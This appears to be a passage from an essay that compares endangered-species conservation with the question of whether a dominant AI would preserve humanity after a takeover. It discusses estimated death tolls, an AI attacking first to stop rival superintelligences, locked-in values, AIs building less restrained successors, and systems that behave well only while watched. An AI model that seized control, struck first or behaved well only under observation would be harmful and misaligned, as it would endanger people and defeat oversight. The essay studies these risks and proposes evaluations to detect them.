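If the United States spent the same share of its roughly $30 trillion economy as the share of sunlight humanity would need, that would come to about $13,600 a year. Congress spends about a thousand times that on listing decisions alone, which supports Christiano's point that people give far more than a billionth to weaker beings. But the money is spread very unevenly. About 275 listed species, roughly a quarter of those examined, each received less than $1,000 a year in direct funding between 1988 and 2002, when the economy averaged around $8 trillion and the sunlight share of it would have been about $3,600. Those species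 also had legal protection, which imposed costs on landowners that don't appear in the budget, so the comparison understates what people gave up for them.

Greenblatt considers a similar failure, in which an AI wants to keep people alive but never gets around to it. He observes that companies and governments almost never do a good job of carrying out tiny, cheap goals unrelated to their main work. He thinks this failure is plausible but unlikely for an AI, since one running an enormous industrial expansion might be better at small tasks than a government department. We can't tell from the conservation record how good an AI would be at such tasks, but the record shows that wanting to save a species and having the money are not enough to save it.

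Better technology also gives an AI more valuable uses for the resources that preserving humanity would take. Soares makes this argument in *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he says he thinks cows survive partly because people can't yet turn a cow's matter into anything more useful to them. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of horses, whose numbers fell by more than 80% from their peak around 1910 after cars arrived. Yudkowsky and Soares think the number would have fallen further if people had invented artificial horses that were cheaper and more fun to ride. The remaining horses survive because some people love them or still find them useful.

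The area around the Sun would be especially valuable to an advanced civilization. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and that a computer's maximum theoretical speed rises with its energy, most of which is in its mass. Governments have tended to put parks on high, remote land that few people wanted, but Earth orbits close to what may be the best site for light-years around.

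Greater wealth would help only if the AI's total resources grew faster than the value of what it gives up by leaving Earth alone. If both grow a thousandfold, c, the share of its resources the AI gives up, stays the same. If the AI reaches a thousand stars like the Sun, and sunlight at Earth is worth no more than sunlight elsewhere, c falls to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹³. The second case seems more likely in the long run, because Earth would stay the same size while the AI's resources grew.

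The US economy more than doubled between 1985 and 2020, and total funding for managing listed species roughly kept pace. But funding per species fell because the list grew even faster. A rich AI might likewise find many other things worth preserving, including other AIs, and humanity would then have to compete with them for resources, even if the total set aside for preservation were large.

### What the AI would be preserving

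Yudkowsky and Soares call people's drive to preserve nature "spotty at best". People campaign for pandas, but few noticed the giant earwig or the gastric-brooding frog before they were gone. People would also be glad to see some malaria-carrying mosquitoes die out. The evidence on government spending is consistent with this. Size and similarity to humans explained decisions about American species much better than how endangered the species were.

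A motive that protects only some species can still help the ones it favours. Musk's case relies on humanity being one of them. When he said that people are more interesting than rocks, Patel replied that they may be less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the same objection and adds that an AI that valued its history could keep a digital record of humanity instead of living people. Such an AI would be acting much like some conservationists, who store the seeds and frozen cells of rare species, though usually as a backup.

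Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the motive to preserve humanity to be mixed with the AI's other aims. Some wasps and flies lay eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat their way out. Many people who want to keep these species would prefer to change them so that the host felt no pain, if they had the technology. An AI that found some human states of mind objectionable might similarly preserve an altered version of humanity without loneliness or music.

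Conservation laws mostly protect species rather than their individual members, and a species can survive with very few individuals. The EU loosened its protection of wolves when there were about 20,000 of them. Twenty thousand people would be one in 400,000 of those now alive. Biologists saved the California condor by catching every wild bird, and conservationists count that as one of their great successes. If an AI preserved humanity the way people preserve endangered species, nearly everyone could die and the rest could live in captivity.

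Estimates of what an AI takeover would do reflect this gap between the species and its members. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would have a 25% chance of killing every human and would kill about half of people on average. He thinks it about 85% likely that a dominant AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, counting cases where someone else, such as an alien civilization, would reward it for doing so. He thinks it about 70% likely that such a motive would be present and sufficient. He calls these figures low-effort guesses, and one commenter on his essay put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10–15%.

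In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin expects either relatively few deaths or complete extinction. He argues that people would fight back, so an AI is unlikely to kill them passively as a side effect of building factories. Endangered species offer little guidance here because they never threatened the power of the people deciding whether to protect them. Soares thinks the AI would also have a reason to attack first, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another that might compete with it. Those who hope an AI would preserve humanity reply that a superintelligence could police people with a trivial fraction of its resources.

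Christiano's argument depends on concern for existing individuals and what they want, not on a conservation ethic. He says people who tried to help a weaker species would usually stop if its members made clear that they hated the help. That would rule out most of the grim outcomes above, and humans, unlike condors, can say what they want. But then the relevant evidence is how people treat individual animals, not the conservation record. People slaughter tens of billions of farm animals a year, mostly because they like eating them. Christiano's answer is that people kill cows for a real benefit and wouldn't do so for an arbitrarily small one. That seems right for most people, but it means the animals' safety depends on people having little to gain from killing them.

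### One ruler instead of many governments

Many competing powers affect the protections people give to species and habitats. Other countries had oryx when Oman gave up most of its sanctuary, a judge stopped the timber sales in the spotted owl's forests, and the next president reversed Trump's cuts to Bears Ears.

A single dominant AI would have none of these checks. Nobody could sue it, and no second government would protect a spare population of humans. If it decided to stop protecting humans, no later election could reverse the decision. Harstad's proposal for a loan that falls due when a country clears its forest would also fail, because it needs an outside party strong enough to collect.

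Competing powers do harm as well as good. In Harstad's calibration to Brazil, a party certain to stay in office cleared only a quarter as much forest. A dominant AI with no successor to fear would be in the same position. It would also have no voters who wanted cheaper petrol, and no industry could lobby it for an exemption. Most importantly, it would not be racing anyone, so a month's delay would do it little harm.

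On these grounds, one dominant AI could be safer for humanity than several competing ones if it cared about humanity, but several would be better if it didn't, since one of them might. There is only loose support for either claim in the record. Harstad's figures come from a model, and even the most secure rulers in history were humans with heirs, armies and neighbours. Oman's sultan had ruled for 37 years when he cut the size of the oryx sanctuary, so a long and secure reign doesn't guarantee protection.

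An AI ruler might also become divided. It could run as millions of copies that do different jobs and receive different updates. If the copies developed different goals, they could compete with one another as governments do.

### How long the promise would have to last

Conservationists hope to save species permanently, but endangered species laws are only about fifty years old. A promise to preserve humanity would have to last far longer. Under the earlier formula, a species with a constant yearly risk h survives T years with probability (1 − h)^T, so even a small yearly risk makes survival unlikely over a long enough period.

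| Period | Yearly risk that leaves a 90% chance of survival | Chance of survival at one in 10,500 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1 in 9,500 | 91% |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 95,000 | 39% |
| 100,000 years | 1 in 950,000 | less than 0.01% |
| 1 million years | 1 in 9.5 million | effectively zero |

The last column uses the rate at which American species have been confirmed extinct after being listed, which probably underestimates the true extinction rate. If an AI protected humanity as well as the United States protects its listed species, people would probably last a thousand years but not ten thousand.

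Faster decisions could make this worse. Opponents of protection in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge failed 114 times over 30 years before they succeeded. An AI that thinks much faster than a legislature could reconsider its policy every day. If each daily review had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to humanity's destruction, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 2,700, and humanity would have a 69% chance of lasting a thousand years.

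All this assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, which might not be true for an AI. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that AIs may be competent and coordinated enough to stop their own values from drifting, in which case even a minimal regard for humanity "persists indefinitely". No human government can choose what its successors will want, but a software system might be able to copy its aims exactly.

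If values could be fixed in this way, one large risk at the start would replace a long series of small ones. Suppose the AI's values never change, and there is a 70% chance that they include enough concern for people from the start. Humanity's chance of surviving is then 70%, whether over a century or a million years. If there is also a 0.1% chance each year that the AI's values change in a way that is fatal to humanity, the chance of surviving a thousand years falls to about 26%.

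An AI could also lock in indifference to humanity, a mistake nobody could ever correct. Human governments can correct their mistakes about a species while some of the animals survive, as Europeans did when they stopped exterminating wolves.

Yudkowsky doubts that an easygoing AI would stay that way. An AI content to use little energy might still build a less restrained successor, because that could be the easiest way to get its work done. Companies also have a reason to replace such an AI, since one that works tirelessly on hard problems earns more money. These arguments are about restraint, but they also apply to concern for people. A successor would share that concern only if its builder thought it was worth the trouble to include.

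A more modest possibility is that the yearly risk falls over time, as it can for a recovering species. If it started at 1% and halved every ten years, humanity would have an 86% chance of lasting indefinitely. This pattern would fit Greenblatt's account, in which most of the danger comes during the takeover and the early industrial expansion.

### Which inferences the record supports

The conservation record disproves the claim that a far more powerful species always destroys weaker ones, since people have spent money and given up timber to save some of them. It also disproves the claim that a powerful agent that wants to preserve weaker species will reliably do so. But humans are only one example of a dominant agent, so we can't infer from their record how often an AI would behave in either way.

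| Claim about a dominant AI | What conservation contributes |
|---|---|
| It might neglect humanity even if it cared and the cost were small | Well supported as a possibility, by neglected species in rich countries |
| It might preserve humanity and let most people die | Well supported as a possibility, because conservation usually protects species and not individuals |
| Its behaviour while protection is cheap would show what it does later | Contradicted by parks on unwanted land and by protections that failed when prices rose |
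| It would protect humanity better as it got richer | Suggested, but spending per American species fell while the economy grew |
| It would keep promises better without rivals or successors | Suggested by one economic model, with little direct evidence |
| It would care about humanity at all | No evidence either way |

The bottom row matters most, and evidence for it has to come from AI systems themselves. Researchers could adapt a method from conservation research, which compares parks on contested land with parks on land nobody wanted. They could give an AI system a task in which it can do better by harming a weaker party, raise the reward in steps, and record the reward at which it causes the harm. A system's restraint when it has nothing to gain, like the survival of a park on land nobody wanted, is weak evidence that the restraint would last under pressure.

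In experiments on protected values, people who refused to trade away a species often found an exception when asked for one, and their answers shifted with the wording of the question. A test of an AI's concern for humanity should therefore describe the same sacrifice as a gain in some versions and as a way to avoid a loss in others. It should also check whether the AI neglects small, cheap protections when it is busy with something else, a failure that Greenblatt describes and Australian officials displayed.

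Researchers could also test whether an AI system's concern for weaker parties survives retraining on unrelated work, and whether the system preserves that concern when it helps train a successor. Developers retrain their models often and increasingly use them to help build the next ones. Measuring the rate of loss per generation would provide the first measured value for AI in the repeated-lapse calculation.

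Even good test results would leave doubt about how an AI would behave without human control, because people can still switch the system off or retrain it during every test. The system may behave well because it has learned that people punish bad behaviour, much as a mining company may stay out of a park because it expects to lose in court. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about unambitious people, whose lack of interest in ruling the universe proves little because nobody has offered it to them. Researchers can try to reduce the doubt by convincing a system in a simulation that nobody is watching, though a capable system may recognize the simulation. They can also study its internal workings for signs of its goals. They can't test the actual situation in advance, in which an AI has all the power and protecting humanity conflicts with its other goals.
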